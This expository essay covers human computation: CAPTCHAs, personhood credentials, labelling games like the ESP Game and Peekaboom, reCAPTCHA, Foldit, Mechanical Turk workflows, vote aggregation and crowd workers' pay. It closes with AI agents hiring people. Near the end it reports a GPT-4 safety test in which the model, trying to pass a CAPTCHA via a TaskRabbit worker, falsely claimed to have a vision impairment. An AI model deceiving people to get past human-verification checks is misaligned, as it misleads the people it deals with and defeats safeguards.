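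In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials* to deal with this. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. The holder can use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential, without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same holder, so it can limit that person to one account or ban them, but it cannot match its records with another website's.

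These methods could spare people much trouble. Older people take longer to solve puzzles. Searles and colleagues found that between 18% and 45% of participants, depending on the pay and the setting, gave up after seeing the first CAPTCHA. Visual puzzles also exclude people who cannot see them, unless the website offers an alternative. A credential would not depend on eyesight or speed, but it would exclude people who lack the documents, device or fixed address that an issuer asks for. If most websites required a credential, an issuer could shut someone out of much of the internet by refusing or withdrawing it.

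The privacy objection is strongest against behavioural scoring, which works better the more data the service has on each visitor. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) calls reCAPTCHA a "tracking cookie farm" that makes money from advertising in the name of security. There is good evidence that the service depends on cookies, but this does not establish why Google runs it. People who clear their cookies or browse privately are still at a disadvantage, because a visitor without a history looks more like a program. When Sivakorn and Gottlieb used fresh browsers without signing in, reCAPTCHA gave them a picture puzzle every time.

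Personhood credentials would reveal less to websites, provided that the cryptography works and the issuer does not help websites identify people. But a holder could still sell or lend a credential, or give it to an AI agent. The website would know that a real person had obtained the credential, but not whether that person was using it.

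## How games and web tests collect answers from people

An ordinary CAPTCHA can't collect new information, because the computer already has the answer to every question. A program that can't describe a photograph also can't judge a stranger's description of it, and the stranger may be careless, mistaken or trying to cause trouble. According to Law and von Ahn, one of the main research questions in human computation is how to get truthful answers from people without *ground truth*, the correct answers normally used as a check.

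One way to catch wrong answers is to pay someone to check each one, but this can cost as much as getting the answers, and the checker may be careless too. In the 2000s, researchers made checking cheaper by designing games and web tests with checks built in.

### Two strangers and one picture

The ESP Game went online in August 2003. Its server pairs two people at random and shows them the same picture. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. Each types words until they have both typed the same one, which earns them points and brings up the next picture. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) gives the example of a player who types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the partner types "handbag" and then "purse". The game stores "purse" as a label for the picture. The pair has two and a half minutes to label up to fifteen pictures, and can skip one only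 if both players ask to.

The ESP Game, named for extrasensory perception, tells players to "think like each other" and never asks them to describe the picture. But two strangers have little besides the picture to guide them, so the easiest way to match is to type what it shows. If each player instead picked ten words at random from the 73,000 in the game's spelling dictionary, they would have a word in common only about once in 700 pictures.

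Once a pair has agreed on "purse" for a picture, that word becomes *taboo*, and the next pair to see the picture has to agree on another. The game displays up to six taboo words and also rejects their plurals and phrases containing them. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected the first labels to be general, such as "man", and wanted to push later players towards more specific words. When pair after pair skips a picture, the game retires it for several months, then brings it back because the words people use for things change.

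Players could still cheat by agreeing in advance, for instance on a popular website, to type "a" for every picture. The server makes this harder by starting games only every thirty seconds, so that friends who log in together probably won't be paired, and by not pairing players with the same internet address. If many people cheated this way, the average time to reach agreement would drop sharply, and the server could respond by pairing players with recordings of earlier, honest games. A recorded partner never types "a", so the scheme would stop earning points. The same recordings let someone play when nobody else is online.

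In its first four months, the game collected 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures from 13,630 people. To test the labels, von Ahn and Dabbish asked fifteen people who had not played to describe twenty of the pictures in six words each. For every picture, at least five of the game's six labels appeared in somebody's description. Another fifteen people judged that, on average, 5.1 of a picture's six labels would help describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and 0.1 had nothing to do with it. The twenty pictures came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels, so they may have been easier to label than most.

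### Labelling the web in a month

An average pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing continuously in pairs would produce about 14 million labels a day. Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that they could label all 425 million pictures then covered by Google's image search in 31 days, or give each picture six labels in six months. They considered 5,000 players a modest number because each of the large gaming websites had more than 100,000 people playing on an ordinary weekday afternoon.

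The calculation is sound, but it assumes that five thousand people play day and night and counts a label as accepted once one pair agrees on it. Requiring two pairs to agree would at least double the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that by July 2008 at least 200,000 people had played and the game had collected over 50 million labels. Five thousand constant players would have produced 50 million in less than four days. Spread over nearly five years, that total corresponds to an average of about ten people playing at a time. Von Ahn and Dabbish had measured how fast people label pictures, but they were too hopeful about how many would keep playing.

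### Why agreement rewards obvious words

A player who recognises an oak does better to type "tree", because the partner is more likely to type it too. The game therefore discourages people from using the knowledge that makes them more useful than a program. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found signs of this in labels from Google's licensed version, launched in 2006. More than a tenth of the taboo words were colours, and 81% of the pictures labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Taboo words were supposed to lead players to more specific labels, but players often typed a synonym instead.

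Jain and Parkes showed mathematically that players have good reason to behave like this. In their model, each player first chooses between low effort, thinking only of the most common words that fit the picture, and high effort, thinking of all the words that fit. The player then decides what order to type the words in. If both players want to match as soon as possible, low effort with the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds for any distribution of word frequencies, unless all the words are equally common. Low effort is the best choice even when the other player chooses high effort.

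The usefulness of basic labels such as "man" or "car" depends on what they are for. Von Ahn and Dabbish pointed out that a blind person is better off knowing that a picture shows a man than knowing nothing. The gain is smaller for image search. Robertson and colleagues noted that Microsoft's search engine already returned 150 million pictures for "car", so correctly labelling one more added little.

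They also built a program that played the game without looking at the picture at all. It started from the taboo words, *T*, and gave each possible next word *t* a score:

P(*t*) × ∏ P(*s* | *t*), with one factor for each taboo word *s* in *T*.

The first term is how common *t* is among all labels. Each other term is how often *s* was already on the list when players added *t* to a picture, adjusted so that a rare combination didn't reduce the whole score to zero. The program then typed the highest-scoring words. Given "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and its human partner had also typed "truck".

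In 205 games the program matched its partner on 69% of all pictures and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word, so it must have matched on only about a tenth of the pictures without taboo words. It therefore depended heavily on what earlier players had seen. It also needed a partner who could see the pictures, because only 17% of the words it typed produced a match.

Even so, the result undermines the reasoning behind the game. Agreement between players is good evidence about a picture only if the picture is all they share, but they also share the list of taboo words. Two copies of this program would type the same words in the same order, so they would agree immediately on every picture without seeing it, and the game would store their guesses as labels.

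Robertson and colleagues suggested giving players more points for matching on words that are harder to predict. If the program gives a word the probability *p*, a match on it would earn −log₂ *p* points, so a word with a probability of one half would earn one point and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would earn ten. "Red" would earn little for a picture already labelled "sunset" and "sky", but more for one labelled "face" and "nose". The game could also ignore "black" for the first ten seconds, or hide the taboo words, which are the program's only clue.

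They did not try these changes on players, but Jain and Parkes analysed a similar one. When players prefer matching on rare words and no longer care about speed, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium. High effort also becomes an equilibrium if word frequencies are like those of English and each step down the frequency ranking adds a fixed number of points. It would be hard to stop players caring about speed in a game that lasts two and a half minutes. The designer also doesn't know in advance which words fit a picture, so Jain and Parkes proposed correcting the points once more people had played.

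### Showing where the object is

The ESP Game can establish that a picture contains a dog, but not where the dog is. Researchers needed the locations of objects to train vision programs. Von Ahn first tried to collect them with a game called Paintball, in which players shot at objects in a picture. He told Science News that the game "was a flop" and "wasn't fun."

His next attempt, Peekaboom, came out in August 2005. One player, Boom, sees a picture and a word that ESP players have given it. The other player, Peek, sees a blank screen and has to guess the word. Each time Boom clicks on the picture, the part within 20 pixels of the click appears on Peek's screen. Boom can also tell Peek whether a guess is hot or cold. If the word is "trunk" and Peek can see most of an elephant, Boom can make a ripple appear on the trunk, which the game calls a ping. When Peek gets the word, both players score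 and they swap roles.

Because the pair is racing against the clock, Boom has a reason to reveal only what Peek needs. If the picture shows a car and a dog and the word is "dog", Boom will click on the dog. Peek doesn't know the word, so a correct guess is good evidence that the revealed area shows the dog.

Nearly 30,000 people had played the game by June 2006, producing about two million successful rounds. In *Peekaboom*, von Ahn, Liu and Blum turned these rounds into locations by keeping the parts of a picture that at least two players had revealed and drawing a rectangle around each cluster. They compared these rectangles with ones that volunteers drew around the objects in fifty pictures, dividing the area the two rectangles shared by the total area they covered. The average was 0.754, which is the overlap between two rectangles of the same size when one is shifted sideways by 14% of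 its width. Three raters also agreed that every ping they checked was inside the right object.

The rectangles are less reliable than the pings because Peek may guess the word without seeing the whole object. Boom usually reveals a dog's face before its legs, and if the face is enough, the round ends with most of the dog still hidden. The lowest overlap among the fifty pictures was 0.552.

The same arrangement can collect knowledge unrelated to pictures. In Verbosity, one player gets a secret word, such as "milk", and completes sentences about it as hints for a partner, who guesses the word. The hints are everyday facts of the kind Lenat wanted for Cyc, for example that people usually eat cereal with milk. While the game was still in development, von Ahn told Science News that it was difficult to find sentences that were both unambiguous and fun to complete.

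Peekaboom also checked its players by occasionally showing them a picture whose objects the researchers had already marked by hand. Anyone who repeatedly clicked in the wrong places, or failed to guess the words, went on a blacklist, and the researchers discarded everything that person had contributed.

### One known word and one unknown word

reCAPTCHA applied this kind of check to every visitor. It came from the Carnegie Mellon group in 2007, and it used a security test that millions of people were already taking to transcribe old books and newspapers. Libraries and companies were scanning these in large numbers, but text-recognition software could not read about a fifth of the words where the ink had faded and the paper had yellowed.

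The system first ran two recognition programs on each scanned page. If they read a word differently, or if the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious and showed it to people. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues reported that at least one program misread about 96% of the suspicious words, while both correctly read 99.74% of the others.

A visitor to a website saw a suspicious word, such as "morning", next to a control word whose correct reading was already stored in the system, such as "overlooks". The system distorted both words further and showed them in random order. If the visitor typed "overlooks" correctly, the system treated the visitor as human and recorded the other answer as a plausible reading. Both programs had also failed to read the control words, so a visitor had little chance of identifying the control word and typing nonsense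 for the other.

Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a reading needed two and a half votes to be accepted. Two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were enough. If the first three people agreed but neither program matched them, the system accepted their reading and used the word as a control word to test later visitors. If six visitors asked for a different word, the system recorded the word as unreadable. About 68% of the words needed only two people, and 4% needed six or more or were unreadable.

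To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had professionals transcribe fifty articles from *The New York Times*, printed between 1860 and 1970. Of the 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. A standard recognition program got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professional transcription contained 189 errors, which the researchers corrected before using it as ground truth. Most of reCAPTCHA's errors arose before any visitor was involved, often because the software had divided a line in the wrong places or had missed a word altogether, so that no visitor could vote on it.

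In one year, visitors to more than 40,000 websites solved over 1.2 billion of these tests and deciphered about 440 million words. This was the equivalent of 17,600 books, since a 400-page book has roughly 100,000 words, of which about 25,000 would be suspicious. By 2012 the project had digitised thirty years of *The New York Times*, according to EduTechWiki.

This was the win-win claim in practice. A program that could read the words would break the test, but it could also transcribe the books. Once Google's network could read distorted text in 2013, there was much less reason to ask visitors to do it.

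### Shapes that a program can score

With pictures and faded words, a computer needs people's help both to produce an answer and to judge one. With other problems, such as a large Sudoku, it can judge an answer quite well but has trouble finding a good one. Predicting the shape of a protein was such a problem. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The natural shape almost always has lower energy than the alternatives, and a program can estimate the energy of any proposed shape. But even a small protein can bend in about a thousand independent ways, which makes far too many combinations to try them all.

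David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used a program called Rosetta to search for low-energy protein shapes, partly by making random changes. Volunteers ran it on their home computers and could watch the search as a screen saver. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some of them wrote in to say the computer wasn't doing very well and they could do better. The laboratory and a group of computer scientists turned the search into a game, Foldit. Players pull and twist a protein, attach "rubber bands" to hold parts together, and use Rosetta for small adjustments. Their score rises as the estimated energy falls. Because the score doesn't depend on players agreeing, and cheating can't lower a shape's energy, the designers didn't need to keep players apart. They let them form teams, chat and share unfinished shapes.

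In 2010 the developers published results for ten proteins whose shapes were not yet public. The players' best-scoring shape was closer to the true one than Rosetta's in five cases, and about as close in three. In the other two, Rosetta's shapes were closer but still basically wrong.

In one of the ten puzzles, the starting shape had two neighbouring strands of the protein in each other's places. To exchange them, players had to pull the protein partly apart, which made the score much worse before it could improve. They did so because they could see where it would lead. Rosetta also tried some partly exchanged shapes, but discarded them because they scored poorly. In the best-scoring player's final shape, the atoms were on average 1.4 ångströms from their true positions, while none of Rosetta's shapes came within two ångströms. An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom.

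Foldit's best-known success concerned a protease from a monkey virus that causes a disease like AIDS. The virus needs this enzyme to mature. Researchers had recorded how crystals of the enzyme scattered X-rays, but such recordings lack part of the information needed to work out its shape. A roughly correct model can supply the missing part, but for more than a decade no model had been good enough.

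*Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) describes how, in a three-week contest, players produced a model accurate enough to solve the protein's structure. They started from ten inaccurate models. A player called spvincent combined parts of several models and greatly improved one region. A teammate, grabhorn, improved the core of the protein, and another, mimi, tucked in a loose loop. The researchers used the game score only to choose which shapes to test against the X-ray data, and mimi's fitted well enough to give them the structure within days.

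Khatib and colleagues also reported where players did badly. In the 2010 round of CASP, a contest in which researchers predict protein shapes before the answers are public, Foldit did worse than the best programs whenever a related protein of known shape was available. Players kept lowering the estimated energy, and often moved parts of the chain that were already right. In other puzzles, Rosetta had already optimised the starting shapes for the same score players used. Almost any change made the score worse, so most players made only tiny changes to shapes that were wrong overall. As with points in the ESP Game, players pursued the score even where it differed from what the researchers wanted.

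*Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (2011) describes how Foldit also made players' skill part of the software, by letting them write their strategies down as "recipes" that the game could run. The players evidently managed to write down a useful part of what they knew, though Polanyi would have doubted that they could write down all of it.

### What AlphaFold did to the task

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of most of the proteins in that year's CASP contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. DeepMind had trained it on the many thousands of structures that experimenters had worked out. After that, there was little reason to ask people to search for the shapes of most ordinary proteins by hand.

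Foldit survived by giving players other tasks. Players had already designed new proteins by 2019, and Baker describes design as the game's current purpose. They also fit models to experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a 2016 contest in which a team of players built a more accurate structure from such data than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs did. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports that players have also improved published structures and that the puzzles will continue.

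AlphaFold works better on some proteins than on others. In January 2026 *Protease‐mediated maturation of M‐PMV reverse transcriptase into a functional heterodimer* described an attempt to use it on another enzyme from the same monkey virus. AlphaFold predicted several conflicting shapes, depending on the random number it started from, and one was nearly identical to the corresponding enzyme in HIV. The researchers thought its training data included too few viral proteins. They called for better experiments to settle the matter and did not suggest asking game players.

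### Work without pay

Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* described von Ahn's games as a way of getting free labour that people do "not even realize they're providing". Von Ahn said much the same in a 2007 talk, where he asked what would happen if people could play games and "accomplish work without even realizing it". A page announcing another of his talks listed "encouraging people to do work for free" among his research interests. He also told Science News that the games could be a new business model, in which people play for free and the company earns money from the data.

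In the Peekaboom paper, von Ahn and colleagues answer the charge that players were unaware of the game's purpose. Its website explained what the game was for, so people took part "willingly and knowingly", and many played because they liked that it had a purpose. They added that they did not intend to use the data for things such as military surveillance.

This is a fair answer for players who read the explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the remarks about people not realising. The assurance about surveillance is also weaker than it sounds, because the same paper announced a plan to release the data publicly, and the researchers' intentions would not bind anyone who downloaded it.

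The players' reward was entertainment. More than 90% of the people who played Peekaboom in its first month returned on another day. One player wrote of playing for eight hours without noticing the time, and another reported a mild case of carpal tunnel syndrome. Both accounts are a little worrying, but anyone who stopped enjoying the game could leave.

People had less choice about reCAPTCHA, because they had to solve it to buy a ticket or open an account. Von Ahn argued that they would have lost the time anyway. In 2007 he told Carnegie Mellon University that people were solving at least 60 million CAPTCHAs a day at about ten seconds each, which came to more than 150,000 hours of wasted work a day. A test with two groups of a thousand users supports his argument, since reCAPTCHA's two words took 13.1 seconds on average and an ordinary CAPTCHA took 13.5.

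So the transcription took no extra time from visitors, provided that the website would otherwise have used some other test. That leaves open who should benefit from the work. At 13 seconds each, the 1.2 billion tests of the first year took more than four million hours. Professional typists would have needed about one million hours for the same books, at the typing speed that von Ahn and colleagues assumed and with two people copying every book to catch errors. Someone would have had to pay the typists. With the tests, the websites got free protection, the owners of the archives got searchable text, and Google bought the company in 2009.

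Foldit gave its players more recognition. They knew what they were working on, and the paper on the monkey virus lists two teams of players among its authors. Crediting players as authors is practical when three people make the decisive moves, but not when millions each read a word or two.

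## How paid crowds are used as steps in a program

Games can collect answers only for tasks that can be made fun, and few people would match invoices to addresses for fun. In November 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies could pay strangers for such work, often a few cents at a time. Amazon had first built the system to find duplicate pages in its own shop, which its software kept missing. It named the service after a supposed chess-playing machine from 1770 that had a person hidden in its cabinet, and sold it as "artificial artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported in August 2026 that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one time, and that the service would close at the end of September.

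### A function that a person answers

A customer, called a requester, could post tasks by hand, but the new feature let a program post them. The program sends Amazon a web form, a price, a time limit and the number of different people who should answer. Workers browse the available tasks, accept one, fill in the form and submit it. The program then collects the answers and either approves them, which releases the payment, or rejects them.

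A programmer can wrap all this in a single function, such as one that takes a photograph and returns "yes" if it shows a dog. The rest of the program can call the function without referring to the people behind it. The worker serves as the human oracle in Shahaf and Amir's theory, except that the worker charges money, takes minutes or hours to answer, and is sometimes wrong.

Programmers normally fix a faulty program by running it repeatedly, but if the program uses paid workers, each run would pay for the same answers again and might get different ones. *TurKit* (2010), a toolkit from Greg Little and colleagues at MIT for writing such programs, saves every human answer when it first arrives. If the program crashes or reaches a question that nobody has answered yet, it stops. Later it restarts from the top, reads the saved answers in a fraction of a second, and continues from the first missing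 one.

With that in place, programmers could combine human answers using the ordinary structures of programming:

- In a sequence, one worker types out a receipt and a second sorts the typed items into categories.
- In parallel calls, a hundred workers each describe one of a hundred photographs at the same time.
- In a branch, the program asks whether a photograph is sharp, and requests a description only if the answer is yes.
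- In a loop, one worker improves a description, others vote on whether the new version beats the old one, and the program repeats this with the winner until the money runs out.

A program can use paid workers to sort items that it can't compare itself. Suppose a hotel wants to rank eight photographs of its rooms by attractiveness. A program can't judge attractiveness, but standard sorting methods require only a decision about which of two items should come first, and a worker can make that decision.

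One such method, merge sort, orders the photographs in pairs, merges the pairs into fours, and merges the fours into a list of eight. To merge two ordered lists, it compares the best remaining photograph from each, moves the winner to the new list, and repeats. This takes at most 4 comparisons for the pairs, 6 for the fours and 7 for the last merge, or 17 altogether. Comparing every photograph with every other would take 28. If three workers judge each comparison at two cents each, merge sort costs at most $1.02, and comparing every pair costs $1.68.

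Merge sort is slower, though, because each comparison in a merge depends on the result of the one before. In the worst case, 11 comparisons have to happen one after another. If each takes five minutes, the hotel waits 55 minutes, whereas all 28 separate comparisons could run at once and finish in about five. People's choices can also form a circle, with the first photograph preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Merge sort usually misses such circles, which the full set of 28 comparisons would reveal.

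Changing the question can save more than changing the algorithm. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), Adam Marcus and colleagues asked workers to rate items on a scale, so that the number of questions grew with the number of items, not the number of pairs. In another experiment, workers looked for matching pictures in two collections. Ruling out obvious mismatches beforehand and showing several pictures in each task cut the cost from $67 to about $3, without much effect on accuracy.

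### Find-Fix-Verify

Editing is harder to divide up than sorting, because there is no short list of possible answers. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) tried dividing it up in *Soylent*, an addition to Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk. They estimated that about 30% of the answers to open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One, given a school essay full of mistakes, corrected a single misspelled word. Others were too keen and made changes nobody had asked for.

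Their solution, *Find-Fix-Verify*, splits the job into three steps and gives each to different people. To shorten a paragraph, it works like this:

1. **Find.** Several workers each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The program keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** For each of those passages, a few other workers see it highlighted in its paragraph and write a shorter version.
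3. **Verify.** A third group sees the new versions in random order and votes against those that contain errors or change the meaning. Nobody who wrote a version may vote. The program discards the losers.

The program ends up with acceptable versions of each passage in different lengths. The writer moves a slider to set the length of the text, and the program picks the combination of versions that fits.

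In the second step, a lazy worker can't choose the easiest thing to fix, because other people have already picked the passage. An overeager worker can't rewrite the rest of the paragraph, because the form accepts changes to that passage only. Splitting the task also makes voting possible, since five versions of one sentence are easier to compare than five edited paragraphs that differ in dozens of ways.

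Soylent shortened five test texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of about $1.41 a paragraph. As a proofreader, it found 33 of 49 errors (67%) and corrected 29 of those 33. Word's own checker found 15, and the two together found 40. The samples were small, and a few shortened sentences still had mistakes or had lost something the author needed. The last step can reject bad versions but can't supply a good one if nobody has written it.

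Shortening a typical paragraph took the workers about two minutes in all, but the writer waited 18.5 minutes because someone had to find and accept the task at each step. Bernstein and other colleagues later got the first workers to respond within about two seconds by paying people a little to stay on call.

### Three votes, five votes

Voting also works for simple questions, where it is the most common check. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time about whether a picture shows a dog, and the workers make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three workers are right, with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five workers, this rises to 94.2%.

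A program can save money by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. The outcome is always the same as with three votes, and because two such workers disagree only 32% of the time, the average number of answers falls from 3 to 2.32.

On a yes-or-no question, voting helps only if workers are right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a larger group is right even less often.

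This can happen on some questions even when the workers are good on average, because people tend to be misled by the same things. Suppose that three quarters of the pictures are easy and each worker gets 95% of them right. The rest show wolves that look like dogs, and each worker gets only 35% of those right. The average is still 80%, but the votes turn out very differently:

| Workers voting | Independent errors | Same average, with misleading pictures |
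|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 75% |

With very many voters, the majority labels every easy picture correctly but gets every wolf wrong. Paying for more than three votes makes the result less accurate, though it looks more reliable because agreement grows. Gertrude Blanch could catch mistakes that her human computers shared because the numbers in a table follow a pattern, but pictures of dogs have no such pattern to check against.

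### Estimating the answers and the workers together

A simple vote also counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. The program could get better answers by weighting each vote by the worker's accuracy, but measuring that accuracy directly would require the right answers, which it doesn't have. In 1979, long before anyone paid crowds online, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the accuracies and the answers together. Their example used five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit 45 patients were for an operation.

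Their method describes each worker by a table of probabilities, πₖ(*a* | *t*), the chance that worker *k* gives answer *a* when the truth is *t*. A table holds more than a single accuracy figure does. It can show, for instance, that someone recognises nearly every dog but also calls half the cats dogs. The method then goes round in a loop:

1. Start with the votes. If two of three workers said "dog", treat the picture as two thirds dog and one third cat.
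2. Estimate each worker's table as if those fractions were correct. A picture that is two thirds dog counts as two thirds of a case in the "dog" row.
3. Work out the fractions again from the tables. The probability that the truth is *t* is proportional to *p*(*t*) × ∏ πₖ(*aₖ* | *t*), where *p*(*t*) is how common *t* is among all the pictures, *aₖ* is worker *k*'s answer, and there is one factor for each worker who answered.
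4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has found that Ann is right 90% of the time and that Bob and Carl are each right 60% of the time, with dogs and cats equally common. Ann labels a picture "dog", and the other two label it "cat". Ann's answer multiplies the odds of a dog by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Bob's and Carl's each multiply them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds come to 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, so there is an 80% chance that the picture shows a dog, although the majority voted for a cat.

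Someone who types "dog" every time has no effect, because that answer is equally likely whatever the picture shows. Someone who mixes up the two buttons and is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as Ann. Panagiotis Ipeirotis and colleagues used this distinction in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2010). A program can correct for the bias of a consistently strict worker but can't use random answers, so a requester who looks only at the error rate may dismiss the wrong person.

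No round makes the observed answers less probable under the model, but the loop can settle on a solution that isn't the best. It also needs enough answers from each worker to fill in a table, but many crowd platform workers leave after a few tasks.

The more serious weakness is that the multiplication in the third step assumes workers make mistakes independently. In the wolf example, a worker who knows wolves will keep disagreeing with the majority, so the method will rate that worker as unreliable. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues added a difficulty for each picture in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), but in their model even the hardest picture can't lower a competent worker's accuracy below 50%, so the model can't represent a picture that most competent people get wrong. To handle such pictures, a requester needs outside information, such as an expert's answers for some of the pictures.

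### When to call a person

Most programs that use people also have a machine's guess to fall back on, so they have to decide which questions are worth paying for. The decision depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's answer is right, *q* the probability that a person's would be, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, *c* the price of asking and *d* the cost of the delay. Asking a person reduces the expected loss by (*q* − *p*) × *L*, so the program should ask when

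(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c* + *d*.

Suppose a program that reads invoice totals can send an invoice to a worker who charges five cents and is right 95% of the time. The delay costs the company another five cents, and a wrong total costs it $2 to correct. The program should then send the invoice to the worker whenever its confidence in its own reading is below 90%. If a mistake costs $20, the threshold rises to 94.5%. If a mistake costs ten cents, the program should never use the worker, even for an invoice it can't read at all. If somebody is waiting at a counter and the delay costs a dollar, the threshold for the original $2 mistake falls to 42.5%.

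Engineers had used rules like this since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked out how to decide whether a character-reading machine should refuse to guess. The arithmetic is easy, but good values for *p* and *q* are hard to get. A program's confidence must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. An overconfident program won't pass its worst mistakes to a person. The value of *q* should also be the person's accuracy on the questions the machine is unsure about, which may be well below their average because whatever confuses the machine, such as a smudged invoice, is often hard for people too.

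A program can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask one more person after several have answered. Ece Kamar and colleagues tested this in 2012 on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. Their system combined a vision program's estimate with the volunteers' answers and stopped asking when another answer was unlikely to help enough to justify requesting it. It matched the accuracy of the full set of volunteers with roughly half the answers.

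People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem, except that *q* changes as they work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors to see whether supervisors notice them, and measuring how supervision gets worse as supervisors tire and as they have more agents to watch. An agent that asks for approval too often may therefore lower the quality of the approvals it gets.

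### What the workers earned

The price *c* in these sums was the worker's pay. Five cents for a thirty-second task comes to $6 an hour, or $3 if the worker spends another thirty seconds finding the task. Requesters could also reject an answer and keep it without paying.

For *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues used a browser extension to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The result depends partly on how one counts time spent searching for tasks, on tasks the worker gives up, and on work the requester rejects.

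They also found that the average requester paid more than $11 an hour. This average can be much higher than the pay for most work, because low-paying requesters may post most of the tasks. If one requester pays $20 an hour for ten tasks and another pays $2 an hour for ten thousand, the average requester pays $11, but almost all the work pays $2. A university that paid its survey participants properly could therefore be typical of requesters and still have little effect on workers' overall earnings.

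Aaron Moss and colleagues gave a more favourable picture in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, based on two surveys of 4,094 American workers. The workers' finances resembled those of the general population, and most did not find requesters abusive. They said it was possible to earn more than $10 an hour, and that they wouldn't give up the flexibility for less than $25 an hour.

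These findings conflict less than they seem to, because what people say it is possible to earn is a different measure from what the median person earns. Hara's recordings are better evidence of median earnings than people's memories are, even though the workers who installed the extension were not a random sample. The surveys are better evidence of whether people wanted the work.

The dispute is about whether the pay is acceptable because workers want the work. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that Amazon and its supporters have argued that the platform was never meant to provide a full-time job. Kauffman worked full time on Mechanical Turk after an illness in 2015 made it necessary to work from home, and rejects the idea that workers simply chose low pay: "I had no meaningful choice." Flexible work is worth most to people who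 can't take other jobs, such as carers and people with disabilities, and they are also in the weakest position to refuse two dollars an hour. So even if a survey finds that workers value the platform highly, the pay may still be unfair.

### Agents that hire people

On Mechanical Turk, a programmer decides in advance which steps go to people, but an AI agent can make that decision while it works. The safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 describes an early example. In a test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers guided the test and operated the website for the model, so it was not hiring people independently.

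By 2026, AI agents could read most CAPTCHAs but still needed people for physical errands such as picking up a parcel. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for such errands. An agent can search for workers and post paid tasks, called bounties, through a conventional programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The website holds the money until the requester approves the worker's proof that the task is done.

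Physical errands are harder to verify than Mechanical Turk tasks. A requester can ask five people to label one photograph and take a majority vote, but it makes little sense to send five people to collect one parcel, so requesters ask for evidence instead. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings and found that 37% required a photograph and 31% required the worker to prove their identity. Providing this evidence is extra work for the worker that the advertised price does not show.

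The marketplace had far more workers than jobs. On 20 February 2026, it reported 539,000 registered workers but had only 303 public bounties, with places for 12,049 workers, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). People had sent in 50,953 applications, but only 295 places, or about 2.4%, were filled. (One sentence in the paper calls the 295 bounties, which can't be right because 168 of the 303 bounties were still open.) Requesters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

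A *WIRED* reporter had a similar experience, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered to work for $5 an hour, heard from nobody, and began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. After two days he had earned nothing.

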